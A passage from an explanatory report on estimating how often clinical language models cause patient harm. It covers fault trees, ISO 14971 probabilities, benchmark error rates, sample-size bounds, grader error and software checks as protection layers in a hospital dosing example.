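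The last column is more useful for deciding what to measure first. With these ranges, the clinician's miss rate makes the most difference. Losing the clinician's check would also increase harm the most, to 6 patients a year, compared with 4 if the rule check were lost. The model harms anywhere from one patient in 20 years, if all four inputs are at the favourable end of their ranges, to 19 a year if all are at the unfavourable end. If a hospital reports only the 1.2, its board won't see this uncertainty.

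### An AND gate between the model and the physician

In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) drew a similar fault tree for a generic imaging workflow, such as using software to look for tumours in scans. They took their method from radiotherapy, where clinics safely run accelerators with many parts that can fail.

The top event of the fault tree is the wrong treatment of a patient, which results from a wrong prescription or wrong administration. In the prescription branch, an AND gate joins a faulty model output with the physicians' failure to recognise the error. Below that, an OR gate joins the two possible causes of the faulty output, a problem with the input and a problem with the model.

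They describe AND gates as a safety feature, because several things have to go wrong together, and advise clinics to start their quality checks at the OR gates, where a single error can pass upwards. In their failure mode analysis, a model that is not robust had the highest score, 240, partly because they gave it the worst possible rating for detectability. They argue that the AND gate can compensate for this, because even an unreliable model could in principle fit into a safe workflow if the clinic put all its effort into making sure that physicians recognise every faulty output. They also point out that only one step would then stand between the model's failure and the patient, so they recommend further measures, such as regular in-house tests with corrupted inputs.

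The tree shows where a barrier belongs, but it has no probabilities, so it doesn't show how much protection an AND gate provides. A physician who misses 20% of errors reduces the harm by 80%, while one who misses 90% reduces it by 10%. On the detectability scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, errors with more than a 20% chance of going undetected get the worst rating, so the clinician in the dosing example is right at that threshold.

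The paper's failure mode table also lists faulty model output as a cause of faulty interpretation by physicians. If so, the two events under the AND gate are dependent, and multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the risk. The problem may be worse with language models. A specialist can look at a scan without the model's markings, but a doctor who receives a dose and a fluent explanation can check the dose independently only by going back to the record and working it out herself.

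### P1 and P2

The medical device standard ISO 14971 divides the same path into two parts. According to *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024), P1 is the probability that the hazard leads to the hazardous situation, and P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm. The overall probability of harm is P1 × P2. The two parts don't need to be independent, because P2 is already conditional on the hazardous situation.

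In the dosing example, the hazardous situation is an order for the wrong dose. P1 per recommendation is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0012, and P2 is 0.1. Their product is 0.00012, or 1.2 harmed patients per 10,000 recommendations.

The hospital could just as well decide that the hazardous situation begins when the dangerous proposal reaches the clinician's screen. P1 would then be 0.006 and P2 0.02. Their product is the same, but each has changed by a factor of five. Even for conventional devices, the boundary is partly a choice. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a study of a syringe pump, includes a case in which a user ignores an alarm, the device turns off, and the harm is "unintended medication". Another team could call unintended medication the hazardous situation and reserve "harm" for the injury that may follow. Two studies' values of P1 are comparable only if both start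 the hazardous situation at the same point.

Measurements of software mostly inform P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a volume of symposium papers, observed that a medical algorithm's alarm rate relates to hazardous situations but does not show how users react or whether patients are harmed.

*Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework*, a November 2025 medRxiv preprint, tries to estimate both probabilities for language models, using the example of a chatbot talking to a user who may be suicidal. The researchers tested 14 open models, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on recognising suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy and conversations that resemble therapy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test material and psychiatrists verified it. The researchers then used the share of cases each model missed in estimating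 P1 and P2.

P1 ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and P2 from 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.6 × 10⁻³. Larger models generally did better, with notable exceptions. Multiplying the two lowest values gives about one in 700 billion, and the two highest give one in 400,000. These are outer limits and need not describe any actual model.

The researchers measured the miss rates on synthetic text. They cannot have observed the smallest P1 directly, because a test would need about 50 million dialogues to produce one such event on average, so it must be the product of several factors. P2 must depend at least partly on assumptions or outside data about how people behave, since nobody in a synthetic dialogue can be injured. Gemini also made frequent errors when it generated the suicidal dialogues, which matter most, so the quality of the test material depended heavily on the psychiatrists' checking.

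The range for P1 covers a factor of 13,000, so a regulator could not use these figures to decide whether a particular chatbot is acceptable. The preprint seems right to claim only that simulation exposes the assumptions and shows where real-world evidence is needed, without replacing regulatory judgment.

*Beyond Simulations* provides some real-world evidence for the first part of the path. It examined 20,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot, where a separate safety classifier also screens conversations. Clinicians confirmed 80 sessions involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the classifier had missed. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of them, so Ash, the second barrier, missed 3 of 80, or 3.75%. An AND gate requires this kind of figure, which measures how often the second barrier fails on cases that got past the first. The count of three is a minimum because the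 clinicians reviewed only sessions that another language model had flagged. A person given a crisis line number may still come to harm, so these sessions provide little evidence about P2.

### How many errors reach the patient

P2 is hard to measure because somebody has to find out what happened to the patient, or work out what would have happened. In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) did the latter for an image classifier called IGUANA. It sorts slides of colon biopsies into normal and abnormal, and is intended to report the normal ones without a pathologist. In a test on 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients of the English health service, it passed 220 abnormal slides as normal, affecting 7.9% of patients.

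In 129 of these cases, IGUANA had analysed every colon biopsy from the examination, so clinicians could review the records and judge how its errors would have affected the patient.

| Judged harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| None | 114 |
| Minimal | 10 |
| Minor | 3 |
| Moderate | 1 |
| Major | 1 |

The errors would have caused no harm in 88.4% of cases. The most common reason was that the patient's other biopsies showed the same disease and IGUANA had classified those correctly. Almost as often, the missed abnormality was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed.

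If an error of this kind is the hazardous situation, P2 is 15 in 129, or 11.6%. The clinicians then repeated the exercise for all the slides, as if each missed slide were the only one the patient had, and found that 57.1% of the errors would have caused harm. The only change was the assumption about what other information the doctors had. A hospital therefore cannot take P2 from a study of a different care pathway, even if both use the same software.

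Evans and colleagues conclude that the tool may be more suitable for use than its error rate suggests. That is reasonable for most of the errors they examined, but nobody observed the harm, and one major case is too few to estimate how often such cases occur. The similarity between the 11.6% and the 10% in the dosing example is a coincidence. Few safeguards protect a patient who takes methotrexate every day on a clinician's order.

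### Answers that are neither safe nor dangerous

Every event in a fault tree either happens or does not. This works for a relief valve that must open, but less well for the biopsy slides. Ten of the 218 missed slides that pathologists re-examined were within normal limits or showed only insignificant changes, and Evans and colleagues note that there is no exact threshold at which a slide becomes abnormal. A language model's answer can also be wrong to different degrees. It may give the right dose with a weak warning, or a slightly high dose that matters only if the patient is frail.

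The reviewers' definition of a dangerous answer affects every number in the tree. A strict panel might count 6% of the answers as dangerous instead of 2%. Most of the additional answers would be only mildly wrong, so a smaller share of the dangerous answers would lead to harm. The final result can stay roughly the same, but only if the hospital uses one definition throughout. Multiplying the 6% from a strict panel by the 10% from a study of serious errors would give a meaningless result. Building separate trees for different levels of severity, such as one for death or permanent injury and another for temporary harm, reduces the problem.

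### Causes missing from the list

The list of possible causes of a language model's wrong answer, unlike the list for a valve failure, remains incomplete. *ClinicalMC* (2026), a benchmark of decisions over the course of a patient's treatment, sorts 200 model errors into unnecessary tests and treatments, overlooked small changes in the patient's condition, wrong diagnoses, reasoning that does not match the patient's condition, and "other errors". A team could place these five categories under an OR gate, but faulty reasoning can cause a wrong diagnosis, so the same error might fit two categories. The team also could not design a safeguard against "other errors", because that category does not identify a specific cause.

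The hospital can avoid depending on such a list by stopping the tree at "the model gives a dangerous answer" and measuring how often this happens in a sample of complete answers. The 2% then includes causes that nobody has named, provided they occur in the sample. For a language model, this is sounder than estimating dozens of causes and adding them up.

Even so, the causes of dangerous answers affect how well the barriers work. The rule check in the example does not look at the dosing interval. Suppose 40 of the 200 dangerous answers have a wrong interval and the check misses all of them, along with 20 of the other 160, which gives the 60 misses in the table. The hospital then switches to a record system that often loses the interval, and now 80 of the 200 dangerous answers have a wrong interval. The check misses all 80 and, at the same rate as before, 15 of the other 120. That makes 95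 misses, or 47.5%, and harm rises from 1.2 to 1.9 patients a year, even though the model still gives dangerous answers 2% of the time and the rule check is the same.

A tree drawn before launch can therefore become wrong without any visible fault. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that medical language models challenge the established principles of risk management. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management*, European device law expects the manufacturer to define, estimate, reduce and monitor risks in sequence, but providers of these models cannot ensure safety from the outset. The changed record system supports this concern. The hospital would notice the extra harm only if it kept recording which kinds of error reach the rule check and recalculated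 the tree.

### Loops between the model and its users

Causes in a fault tree only lead upwards, but a conversation loops back, because what the doctor types next depends on what the model has just written. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* cites earlier work in which changing the style of patients' messages altered the models' clinical outputs, with larger disparities in conversations. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports on a test of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, which found that chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns of thought in vulnerable users. Because a dangerous exchange can develop over several messages, assigning a probability to each message may miss it.

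The model also influences the clinician, the barrier that is supposed to catch its errors. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a simulation in which replies that clinicians wrote by themselves differed significantly in content from the model's drafts and from the replies they wrote with its help. The researchers regard this as early evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The clinician's 20% in the dosing example therefore depends partly on how the model presents its answer.

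Errors can also recur through the patient's record. Suppose a clinician orders a wrong dose on Monday, and on Tuesday the model's output repeats it from the record. If each dangerous order has a 0.25 probability of leading to another, the 12 orders a year become 12 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + …) = 16, and harm rises from 1.2 to 1.6 cases a year. The increase would be larger for a drug like methotrexate, because a second overdose is more dangerous than the first.

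A team can represent this loop by drawing one tree for each day and using Monday's result as an input to Tuesday's tree, but the number of branches soon becomes unmanageable. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* proposes simulating the hospital instead, with one program for beds, staff and equipment and another for the patient's disease, so that each decision by the model changes the situation for the next one. Such a simulator could count how often an early error leads to a later one, but its developers would have to supply the probabilities that govern the simulated patients and staff.

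## Measuring how often the model gives a dangerous answer

The fault tree for the dosing model uses an invented figure of 2% for the share of the model's answers that are dangerous. To measure this rate, the hospital has to run the model on a set of cases, have someone judge the answers and count the dangerous ones. The measured rate is for one task, one mix of patients, one version of the model and one prompt. The prompt here means everything the model receives, including the vendor's instructions and any extracts from the record or a guideline. If any of these four changes, the rate may no longer apply.

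### How the prompt changes the rate

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the material supplied with a question affects a model's answer. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if a doctor acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. The table gives averages over all the models.

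| Material supplied with the question | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Results of one search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Report from several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| Short explanation by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |

The clinician's explanation removed almost four-fifths of the high-risk errors. This is a best case, because the clinician knew the right answer when writing it, and a search program does not have access to that answer.

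Wind and colleagues' averages support a milder claim than their conclusion that safety did not track accuracy. In every row of the table, high-risk errors make up between 40% and 47% of the wrong answers, so high-risk errors and wrong answers mostly rise and fall together. The exception is the step from one search to several, where accuracy improves by two points but high-risk errors become slightly more common. A hospital choosing between set-ups that differ by a few points in accuracy therefore has to count the dangerous answers separately.

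Small changes of wording can matter too. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify patients' diabetes risk as high or low. They used three phrasings to state how many times worse it was to miss a patient than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse. The answers shifted consistently in the right direction as this ratio changed in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. These are small, older models, so the result is a reason to test the exact prompt rather than evidence about current systems.

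The clinician also writes part of the prompt. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that, in a test of 21 models, models repeated harmful next steps from a clinician's reasoning. How much they did so varied with the model and the severity of the harm. A dosing model tested only on neutral questions may therefore do worse when a doctor types "I was going to give 10 mg daily, is that right?"

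### Measured rates

The most detailed measurement for open-ended advice is NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties from real written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient, and changed incidental details to protect the patients' identities. Language models then proposed good and bad options for each case, such as tests, drugs and follow-up visits, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 in total.

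Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the option could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that carrying it out could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the omitted option 9 or the chosen option 1.

Wu and colleagues ran the automated tests in May and June 2026 on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. The clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

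Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a critical test. An omission harms the patient only if the doctor treats the advice as complete and does not think of the missing step. The automatic grader also often counted a step as omitted when the answer only implied it. Both points suggest that the rates overestimate what would happen in practice. The requirement for unanimity lowers the rates, because it excludes errors that only two of the three physicians considered severe.

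Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 generalist physicians in a randomized study. The score combined how many of the right steps a plan included with how well it avoided wrong ones, weighted by severity. Physicians scored higher with an AI assistant than with conventional resources, but still below the leading models working alone. Many of the omitted steps concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors may not consider part of such an answer, so the scores may understate what the physicians know.

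A study of medication reviews is closer to the dosing example. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the coded records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model looked for problems with each patient's drugs and proposed what to do about them, and an experienced clinician judged its answers. The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem that needed action, and 12 of the other 71. But its answer was completely right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

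The researchers sorted 178 failures into five types.

| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Treating 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as a duplicate, when the patient needs both to make 3.75 mg |
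| Wrong facts | 25 | Stating that a brand of isosorbide mononitrate contains clopidogrel |
| Right aim, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

A clinician judged that 48.3% of these failures would cause no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm if someone followed the advice without review. One failure could have caused severe harm. The rate of dangerous answers in this sample is therefore 53% if any failure counts, around 5% if only moderate or severe harm counts, and 0.4% if only severe harm does. The team has to choose one of these definitions before it enters a figure in the fault tree.

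The newest figures for current frontier models come from *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark that the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies released on 1 October. It tested whether twenty models flagged dangerous conditions when given summaries of what synthetic patients had told a general practitioner. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the 640 serious cases and GPT-6 Astra missed 2.2%. The model from the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b, missed 7.7%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B missed 49.4%. A rate measured on last year's model can be several times too high or too low for this year's.

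A model can achieve a low miss rate by flagging every patient, so the miss rate should be reported with the false alarm rate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both flagged more than a quarter of the patients with harmless conditions. Cortico Health Technologies also told seven models that the clinician had a harmless diagnosis in mind, and found no consistent effect on their errors. Mentioning a harmless diagnosis is a milder influence than a clinician proposing a harmful step, and the company tested only one wording.

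The benchmark has weaknesses. Its summaries contain no examination findings or test results, and the models cannot ask questions. Two of the ranked models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, supplied the reference judgments that the company used to validate its scoring rules. The results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many real patients a model would put at risk.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article from a group that includes employees of the company Atman Labs, cites a study of a decision support system in use at sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics. The system's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. Follow-up found no resulting injuries. Only the rate of harmful recommendations belongs in the fault tree, because guideline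 agreement does not measure how often advice is harmful.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a test finds no dangerous answers at all in n cases. This doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 cases and no dangerous answers, the bound is 1%. A model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

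A single dangerous answer raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs more cases.

| Claimed rate | Cases needed with no dangerous answer | Cases needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 30 | 47 |
| Below 0.01 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The same arithmetic works for a barrier's PFD, but only dangerous answers count as cases. To show that the rule check misses fewer than 1% of them, the hospital needs to test it on about 300 dangerous answers. If 2% of the model's recommendations are dangerous, it would have to make about 15,000 recommendations to produce that many.

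In the NHS study, the clinician judged none of the failures likely to cause death. With 277 patients, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is 1.1%. That result is consistent with as many as 108 potentially fatal answers a year at a hospital that makes 10,000 recommendations a year. The true number is probably far lower, but the study is too small to show this.

If dangerous answers are fairly common, the hospital needs an estimate of their rate rather than a bound. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point requires about 750 independent cases. If the measured rate is 2%, the range in the sensitivity table for the dosing model would narrow from 1–4% to 1–3%.

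The 3/n rule requires that the cases are independent of each other and come from the same mix of patients as the model will be used for, that someone recognises every dangerous answer, and that the model and prompt stay fixed. If a developer finds an error, edits the prompt and repeats the test on the same cases, a clean result is weak evidence about new patients, because the developer has fitted the prompt to those cases. After editing the prompt, the developer has to restart the count from zero with new cases.

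### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Running the same case repeatedly shows how much a language model's answers vary, but 100 cases run 30 times each are not equivalent to 3,000 different cases. Suppose the dosing model always gets methotrexate wrong when the record contains a daily interval, and 1% of patients have such a record. A random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), in which case no number of repeated runs will reveal the error.

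Statisticians describe this with the correlation between runs of the same case, ρ. It is 0 if the runs are as different as runs of unrelated cases and 1 if every run of a case has the same outcome. With n cases and m runs of each, the effective number of cases is roughly:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a hospital runs each of 100 cases 10 times, and the correlation between answers to the same case (ρ) is an illustrative 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 180 independent cases. More runs per case can't raise that figure above 200. If the software always picks the most probable token, ρ is close to 1 and extra runs add almost no information.

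The radiology results suggest that the correlation can be high even between different models. Wind and colleagues found that, without extra material, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions out of 200. Those 15 questions account for at least a third of the high-risk errors in that condition. A test that left them out would have made every model look much safer.

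Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases by changing details that should not affect the advice, and performance fell for every model. This is a useful test of robustness, but the 1,100 tasks still cover only 100 clinical problems. If a model made severe errors in 3 of 100 independent cases, the 95% interval for its severe error rate would run from 0.6% to 8.5%, so a reported rate near 3% on this benchmark leaves considerable doubt about the true rate.

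Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show how often chance alone changes an answer. Normand and colleagues ran their model ten times on each patient. When the model flagged a patient the first time, it flagged them again in 96.4% of runs, so on a typical repeat it would miss about 7 of the 206 patients with problems. The model caught all 206 in the original result, and the published 95% interval for that result has an upper limit of 1.8% for the miss rate, half the rate estimated from the repeats.

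The likely explanation is that seeing the model's answer while judging the patient made the clinician more inclined to agree with it. Normand and colleagues estimate that this inflated overall agreement by at least 7.9 percentage points. The interval accounts for chance variation in which 206 patients were sampled, but not for errors in the clinician's judgments.

### Patients the test leaves out

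A test also provides little information about patients who seldom appear in it. Suppose the dosing model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 cases, so the upper bound on the rate of such answers is 0.1%. Only 30 of those patients (1%) had severe kidney disease, compared with 5% on the ward where the hospital installs the model.

For patients with severe kidney disease, 30 cases without an error give an upper bound of 10% on the error rate. If all the model's errors fell in this group, the rate on the ward could be as high as 5% × 10% = 0.5%, five times the bound from the test. In general, the bound can grow by as much as the largest factor by which any group's share increases. If the test had included nobody with severe kidney disease, it would give no bound for them, and the model could be wrong every time in that group, making the rate on the ward 5%.

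In the frontier model results, GPT-6 Astra missed 14 of the 640 serious cases (2.2%), and 11 of those 14 were among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer. It missed about 0.5% of the other serious cases. At these rates, it would miss about 9% of serious cases in a clinic where one serious patient in five had pancreatic cancer.

Cortico Health Technologies recalculated its results to allow for this. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what a program would get by flagging everyone with the same condition. The 95% interval is 69.5 to 77.3 if the company resamples patients within each condition, but 56.6 to 87.3 if it resamples whole conditions. The wider interval applies to a clinic with a different mix of diseases.

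Test designers often have good reasons to remove the hardest cases, but a real clinic cannot exclude those patients. The same company set aside cases whose right answer nobody could determine from the summary. In an audit of 150 cases, reviewers judged 27.0% of the models' answers to such cases unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases the company kept.

Sivanathan and colleagues describe the same pattern elsewhere. In one study, an autonomous primary care system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which the system's confidence passed a threshold, and in 87.0% of the others. A trial of AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, accepted only urgent care patients whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the trial provides no evidence about emergencies.

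They conclude that there is not yet evidence for letting models triage patients alone, which seems right for the studies they discuss. The conclusion does not apply in the same way to the dosing model, because a clinician has usually examined the patient before asking for a dose. The hospital still has to check which patients its test excluded.

Deliberate oversampling is easier to correct. Normand and colleagues drew 100 of their original 300 patients from those who met at least one indicator of risky prescribing, although only about 4% of the patients in their test population did. This provides more information about high-risk patients, but the raw rate in the sample no longer represents the population. The hospital can estimate the overall rate by measuring the rate in each group and weighting it by that group's share of actual patients. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate then comes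 from the groups with few sampled patients.

### The limit on testing for very low rates

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, by the 3/n rule, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running day and night.

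Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that, without other evidence, a program that has run for a certain time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, if the dosing model has given 3,000 safe answers, there is roughly a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will all be safe. They also examined other kinds of evidence, such as experience with similar programs, and found that these were not enough to show that a program met the most demanding targets.

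Testing may still work for modest targets, despite the limits these papers describe. A language model answers in seconds, so running 30,000 cases is practical. It is harder to find 30,000 independent cases that resemble the hospital's patients and to judge the answers. NOHARM used 12,747 expert ratings for 100 cases. At the same level of detail, 30,000 cases would require about 3.8 million ratings.

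### When another language model does the grading

Because expert judgment is expensive, researchers increasingly use one language model to grade another. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar et al., 2026) found 49 studies that did so. Agreement between model graders and experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documents such as clinical notes, but from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Physicians agree with each other only slightly better on such reasoning tasks. A model grader can therefore be about as good as a second doctor and still produce an unreliable count of dangerous answers.

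Two kinds of grading error affect the count. If a grader catches a share s of the dangerous answers and wrongly marks a share f of the safe ones, then for a true rate p the measured rate is:

ps + (1 − p)f

If the true rate (p) is 2%, the grader catches 90% of dangerous answers (s), and its false alarm rate (f) is 3%, all invented figures, then the measured rate is 4.7%, and more than half of that is false alarms. The hospital can solve the equation for p if it knows s and f exactly. But when dangerous answers are rare, a small uncertainty about f can obscure the true rate. If f could be anything from 1% to 5%, the same 4.7% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to 4.2%.

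Missed errors matter more when the grader reports no dangerous answers. If it reports none in 300 cases but catches only half of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 2%, instead of the 1% that would apply if it caught them all.

The share of errors the grader catches is hard to establish. Of the 49 studies, 13 used no human experts to check the grader, and the others used a median of three. Thirty-six did not test for bias, and none tested whether graders judged severity correctly. Li and colleagues are most concerned about graders that share training data or architecture with the models they assess. If neither model has learned that trimethoprim makes methotrexate more toxic, the dosing model will leave out the warning and the grader will pass the answer. The grader may catch 90% of errors overall but almost none that result from a gap in knowledge both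 models share.

NOHARM reduced the risk by having physicians decide in advance which steps were harmful, so the grader only had to match the text of an answer to their list. The grader's chance-corrected agreement with physicians on 1,410 labels was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. Wu and colleagues also tried graders from several companies to check that none scored its own maker's models more generously. This method is much stronger than asking a model whether an answer looks safe, but an overall agreement score does not show what share of the severe errors the grader misses.

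To find that share, clinicians have to read answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the grader passes 2,900 of 3,000 answers from the dosing model, and clinicians read a random 300 of the passed answers and find nothing dangerous. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the passed answers, or 29, could still be dangerous. To lower that bound to 0.1%, clinicians would have to read about 3,000 answers, more than the grader passed. A grader therefore saves little work when the hospital wants to show that an error is rare, though it can save most of the work of estimating a common one.

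## Software checks as safety barriers

Once a hospital has measured how often its model gives a dangerous answer, it knows how many demands its barriers will face. In the dosing example, the first barrier is the rule check, which misses 30% of dangerous answers (an invented figure). Other software safeguards include having the model search a guideline before it answers, adding a safety reminder to its instructions, and having a second model review the answer. The hospital has to decide which of these count as protection and how much risk reduction to credit to each.

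### The four tests of a protection layer

Process engineers make this decision with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They take one accident scenario, estimate how often its initiating cause occurs, and multiply that frequency by the PFD of each layer that could stop the accident. A layer enters the calculation only if it passes four tests:

- Specific: it can detect and stop this particular accident by itself.
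- Independent: it still works when the initiating cause has occurred or another layer has failed.
- Dependable: its PFD is 0.1 or lower by convention, which means a risk reduction factor of at least 10.
- Auditable: engineers can inspect it, test it and keep records of how it performs.

The relief valve on the pressure tank passes all four tests. The tank's ordinary pressure control often fails the independence test, because a fault in that control may have caused the pressure to rise. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how the ATLAS experiment at CERN separates control from safety, with one system to run the detector and a dedicated safety system that can shut equipment down independently of it.

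Sakharov also describes a 2008 accident at CERN that shows the weak point of the specificity test. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the accelerator tunnel, at a flow rate well above that of the worst leak an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. A protection designed for the smaller leak could have passed the test on paper.

The 0.1 threshold is debatable, since a check that stops 70% of dangerous answers is still useful, and the fault tree for the dosing model included it. LOPA leaves such a check out because the method works in rough factors of ten, often with generic PFDs, and a weak layer may be much weaker than estimated. A hospital that has measured the 30% miss rate on its own model's answers can reasonably use that figure in a fault tree, but it still shouldn't call the check a protection layer.

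### Fixed limits and interaction tables

A fixed check is easy to audit. Pharmacists can read every limit, trace it to a source and look up which proposals the check blocked. The same proposal with the same patient data always gives the same result, and a persuasive explanation from the model has no effect on it.

It is less certain that the rule check is independent of the model. The two share no parameters, but both take the patient's weight from the same record. If someone entered 154 pounds as 154 kg, a weight-based dose and its limit will both be more than twice what they should be. The check also loses independence if a language model has to extract the dose from free text before the program can compare it with the limit. Separate fields for the amount, unit and interval avoid that problem.

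The rule check fails the specificity test for daily methotrexate because its limit applies only to single doses. A second limit of 25 mg on the weekly total would block the daily proposal. In the fault tree example, wrong intervals accounted for 40 of the 60 dangerous answers that the check missed. If the new limit caught 36 of those 40, the check would miss 24 of the 200 dangerous answers, or 12%, which is a risk reduction factor of about 8. The new limit would have to catch all 40 for the check to reach the threshold of 10.

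To show with 95% confidence that the check's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.1, the hospital must test it on about 30 dangerous answers with no misses, by the 3/n rule. A check with a true PFD of 0.05 has only a 21% chance of stopping all 30 (0.95³⁰), so the hospital should plan a larger test that allows for a few misses.

A program can catch some omissions by checking the full drug list the patient would have after the order against an interaction table. If the model proposes methotrexate without mentioning that the patient should stop trimethoprim, its answer contains no wrong statement to detect, but the resulting list contains both drugs, so the program flags the pair. This works only if the patient's record includes the trimethoprim.

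*The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2025) addresses invented content in another safety-critical task, monitoring the side effects of medicines. A program could compare the drug names in a generated summary with those in the original report. This would catch an invented drug, but not a summary that names the right drug and misstates what happened to the patient.

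This gap between obeying rules and being right appeared in a test of fixed checks in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026). The program applied five sets of rules to a model's output, covering format, completeness, authority, use of tools and consistency. It tried to repair outputs that broke a rule, and withheld any it could not repair so that a clinician could review them. On 2,935 scenarios drawn from patient encounters at three hospital sites, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules in 24.9% of cases without supervision. With all checks and repairs in place, 98.0% of outputs passed, and 0.0% of the outputs users would see broke a rule.

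The violation rate of zero is largely built into the method, because the program withholds outputs that fail its own rules. An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the cases without knowing which had passed. Five of the 30 outputs that had passed were potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological condition and an inappropriate drug. With one reviewer and 30 outputs, the 95% interval for the harmful share runs from 7% to 34%. A hospital that used the violation rate as a PFD would be counting rule violations rather than harmful outputs that the program failed to stop.

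Some designs move the arithmetic out of the language model. One example is TDM-AID, a system for adjusting doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. In a study summarised by Apolitical, a network for public servants, researchers tested the system on 30 past cases from a Malaysian hospital. A conventional program did all the calculations correctly. The parts that depended on a language model did less well, and the advice on when to take the next blood sample was wrong in every case.

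TDM-AID also recommended doses above a preset safety threshold in five of the 30 cases (17%). Correct arithmetic therefore does not guarantee an acceptable dose, because a person or software still has to choose the inputs and the target and turn the result into a recommendation. A dose limit should apply to that final recommendation, wherever the calculation took place.

### Retrieved documents

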